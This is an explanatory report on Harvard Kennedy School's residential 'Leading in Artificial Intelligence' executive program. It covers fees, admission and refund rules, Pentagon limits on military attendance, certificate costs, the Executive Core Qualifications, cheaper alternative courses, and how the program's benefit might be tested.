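Goel became chair between July 2022 and May 2026, most likely after the July 2025 session, since the consulate would probably have said so if Goel had been in charge that week. By March 2026 the program was on Goel's Harvard Kennedy School profile, *Sharad Goel*. Waldo may not have been Goel's immediate predecessor, because Levy could have chaired the 2025 session. Levy comes first in the consulate's list, which isn't alphabetical.

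The school gives applicants a draft schedule and warns that the classes, speakers and order may change. The 2026 schedule is unknown, and no participant seems to have published an account of that year's session. In November 2026 the school was still advertising the same four objectives in the university's catalogue. None of them mentions AI agents, which came up on two of the five days in 2025.

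## Cost, admission and alternatives in 2026

In May 2026 Harvard Kennedy School was charging $11,700 for the program. The fee covers tuition, housing, course materials and most meals, but not travel.

In late November, Harvard University's catalogue still listed the same price and the May 17 deadline. The other deadlines on the page run from late November to early June, so it probably lists only upcoming ones. The May deadline is therefore more likely to be in 2027 than 2026, and the deadline for any 2026 session is unknown. Harvard Kennedy School generally closes applications two months before an on-campus program starts, so a May 2027 deadline would put the next session in mid-July 2027.

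The fee has probably risen over the years. The older description on ShortCoursesPortal gives $10,500, about 10% less, but has no date.

Organizations that send five or more people get 10% off, so five places would cost $52,650 instead of $58,500. Veterans can use their federal education benefits for some of the school's on-campus programs, but only toward tuition and materials. The program page lists only the $11,700 total, so veterans would have to ask how much of it is for housing and meals.

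### Admission, refunds and attendance

Most people the school admits to its executive programs have at least ten years of professional experience. Applicants need fluent English but no particular degree. The school admits qualified people as they apply, while it has space, and usually answers within three weeks.

Applying at the last minute is risky because, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Financial Information*, people who withdraw less than 30 days before the program starts forfeit any tuition they have paid. Someone who applies two months ahead and waits three weeks for an answer has between five and six weeks left before the start, and so little more than a week to withdraw without losing tuition. If the school cancels a program, it refunds the tuition but not flights or other expenses.

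Participants from abroad need a B-1 business visa rather than a student visa, and Harvard Kennedy School warns that getting one can take several months. The refund policy contains no exception for people whose visas arrive too late.

Participants must be free of work duties for the whole program. To receive the certificate, they must attend every class and take part in all group work and events. Since January 2026, the school has housed participants in most programs at the Charles Hotel, less than a five-minute walk from class, so the early shuttle buses of 2022 probably no longer run.

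### Military participants

The school still lists military leaders among the program's ideal participants, but those on active duty may no longer be able to attend. *Rebuilding the Warrior Ethos in Professional Military Education* (2026), a Department of War memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on February 6, ends graduate-level military education, fellowships and certificate programs at Harvard for active-duty service members starting in the 2026–27 school year.

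The memo does not mention executive education. A week-long course that ends in a certificate might count as a certificate program, or the term might cover only longer courses. Duke Law's *Defense Department Cuts Ties With Harvard University* notes that the Pentagon did not say which programs it meant. Parnell (2026) promised in *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman, Sean Parnell* that service members and civilian staff already enrolled could finish, which suggests that the department's civilians may be affected too.

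Two Military.com articles differ on whether the Pentagon's restrictions on attending Harvard apply to people who pay their own way. *Why the Pentagon Is Cutting Off Harvard and What That Means* (2026) interprets the policy as covering professional education programs only when the department sponsors the student. *Harvard Kennedy School Prepares Contingency Plans After Pentagon Restricts Military Participation* (2026) raises the possibility that active-duty officers could be barred regardless of who pays, because they need their commanders' approval to attend. The question matters to the school because thousands of officers and civilian defense officials have taken its executive courses since the early 2000s. A July 2026 session would have come before the new school year, so the 2027 session is the first the policy could clearly affect. An officer who wants to attend should get written approval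 before paying.

### The cost of an Executive Certificate

The Executive Certificate in Technology and Public Leadership requires three programs in two years, and participants get $1,500 off the last one. They may mix online and on-campus programs, and can count eligible ones they have completed since July 1, 2024.

Harvard Kennedy School's *Level Up with the Technology and Public Leadership Executive Certificate* gives these rules at the top of the page but lists a six-year limit and a $500 discount further down. The school's general FAQ shows that the second set of rules applies to its four older certificates.

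The table gives prices for three possible sets of programs. All prices except the AI program's fee come from Harvard University's catalogue in early December 2026. Harvard Kennedy School advertises the leadership programs alongside the certificate, so they are presumably eligible.

| Set | Technology programs | Leadership program | Total fees | After discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on campus | Leading in Artificial Intelligence ($11,700); Leadership in Emerging Technology ($11,200) | Leadership Decision Making ($11,300) | $34,200 | $32,700 |
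| One week on campus, the rest online | Leading in Artificial Intelligence ($11,700); AI in Action ($2,495) | Strategic Leadership ($5,900) | $20,095 | $18,595 |
| All online | AI in Action ($2,495); Cybersecurity ($5,100) | Strategic Leadership ($5,900) | $13,495 | $11,995 |

The all-online certificate costs only $295 more than the AI program alone, although the on-campus fee includes a hotel. Prices may rise before a participant finishes. Harvard Kennedy School's *Leadership in Emerging Technology* lists a fee of $10,900 for April 2026, $300 less than in December. The two-year limit could also be awkward, because both sessions of the AI program with firm dates were in July. Someone who misses one may have to wait a year for the next.

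### The Executive Core Qualifications

Anyone entering the Senior Executive Service, the US government's corps of top managers, must meet the Executive Core Qualifications, with which the school says the program aligns. As listed in OPM's *Executive Core Qualifications*, a page by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, there are now five:

- Commitment to the Rule of Law and the Principles of the American Founding: knowing the American system of government, upholding the Constitution and serving the public
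- Driving Efficiency: managing budgets and resources, cutting waste and improving processes and technology
- Merit and Competence: technical skill, problem solving and adaptability
- Leading People: inspiring staff, developing them and holding them accountable
- Achieving Results: turning strategy into action and meeting the goals that superiors set

The AI program fits best under Driving Efficiency, which includes exploring emerging technology, using it to improve results and keeping systems secure. The program page mentions "one or more" qualifications without naming them.

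The current list dates from May 2025 and took effect that October. *Hiring and Talent Development for the Senior Executive Service* (Ezell, 2025) presented it as a way to remove diversity criteria and to choose executives who would carry out the president's agenda. In an earlier revision in January 2025, OPM (2025) assessed whether new executives needed skills in AI and data, and found considerable evidence that both were important. None of the current definitions mentions AI by name.

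Taking the program doesn't satisfy any of the five requirements. Harvard Kennedy School says the alignment is its own judgment, not a certification by OPM. Under the 2025 rules, candidates submit a résumé of at most two pages instead of ten pages of essays, and then have structured interviews. A candidate could list the program on the résumé, but would probably have more to say in the interview if they had since used AI to fix something at work.

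### Cheaper courses

Harvard offers three cheaper ways to study much of the same material. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to strengthen the US civil service, runs a free program for senior officials. The table compares these options with the residential week.

| Course | Cost | Hours | Live teaching | Admission | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading in Artificial Intelligence | $11,700, with housing and most meals | About 25 of classes in 2022; now unknown | All week, on campus | Application; most participants have 10 or more years' experience | Certificate of completion; counts toward an Executive Certificate |
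| Generative AI: How to Use It and Why It Matters | $1,995 | 24 to 30, over six weeks | Three online sessions | Registration and a short questionnaire | Certificate of completion; does not count toward an Executive Certificate |
| AI in Action | $2,495 | 17 | All of it, online | Application; no required degree | Certificate of completion; counts toward an Executive Certificate |
| Open version of the 2024 degree course | Free | About 15.5 | None | Open to anyone | Unknown |
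| AI Government Leadership Program | Free | 19, over four months | All of it, online | Competitive; senior US federal, state and local officials only | Unknown |

A senior American official should probably start with the Partnership for Public Service's free *AI Government Leadership Program*. It consists of a one-hour orientation and six three-hour sessions on subjects such as AI strategy, governance and staff culture. Participants can keep working between sessions, and an executive coach leads each group. Applications for the fall 2026 round closed on July 10. Microsoft and Google.org, Google's charity, pay for the program. Microsoft and Google both sell AI to governments, so participants may want a second opinion on any purchasing advice they hear.

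*AI in Action* suits a manager with a specific problem to solve. Participants bring a challenge from their own organization, get feedback on it in small groups, and leave with a draft plan for a pilot project. Harvard Kennedy School says the program covers prediction as well as generative AI. A tax agency that wants to improve how it selects audits may therefore get more from it than from the residential program, whose current objectives are mostly about generative AI.

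The six-week online course costs $1,995 and is for people who mainly want to understand generative AI and use it in their own work. It offers three live sessions, contact with other participants, a certificate and perhaps more recent material than the free open course. The free course's explanation of how models learn should remain accurate, but its advice on particular tools may not. Harvard Kennedy School recommends a basic knowledge of probability and some experience with ChatGPT or a similar tool for the free course. Anyone unsure about paying can try a session of the free course first.

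The residential program is hard to justify on content alone. If it still has about 25 hours of classes, each hour costs roughly $470, compared with about $150 for AI in Action, though some of the difference pays for the hotel and food. The extra money also buys a week away from the office with several dozen experienced people. That may be worth it to someone whose employer is paying and who wants to trade experiences with officials from other countries. It makes less sense for someone paying out of pocket who mainly wants to learn how chatbots work.

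### Evidence that the program helps

The program page has testimonials from two unnamed people. One calls AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution, which is a reason to learn about AI but not to do it at Harvard. The other says they got "exactly what I was looking for" and expects to use it at work immediately. Harvard chose both testimonials, presumably over less enthusiastic ones.

Joanne Sweeney's podcast and the Philippine consulate's news release are also favorable. They show what participants did during the week and that at least one of them enjoyed it, but not whether anyone later used what they learned to avoid a bad purchase, write a better rule or catch a chatbot's mistake.

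Even a follow-up survey of participants would be hard to interpret. People who apply are already interested in AI, and many would have learned about it anyway from colleagues, cheaper courses or using it themselves. A fairer test would compare participants with similar people who didn't get a place. The school says its programs often fill up, so in a busy year it could assign the last places by lottery. Six months later, it could give both groups the same tasks, such as finding the wrong deadline in an AI-written letter to tenants. In a class of about 75, the lottery might cover only 20 or 30 places, so the test would detect only a large benefit.
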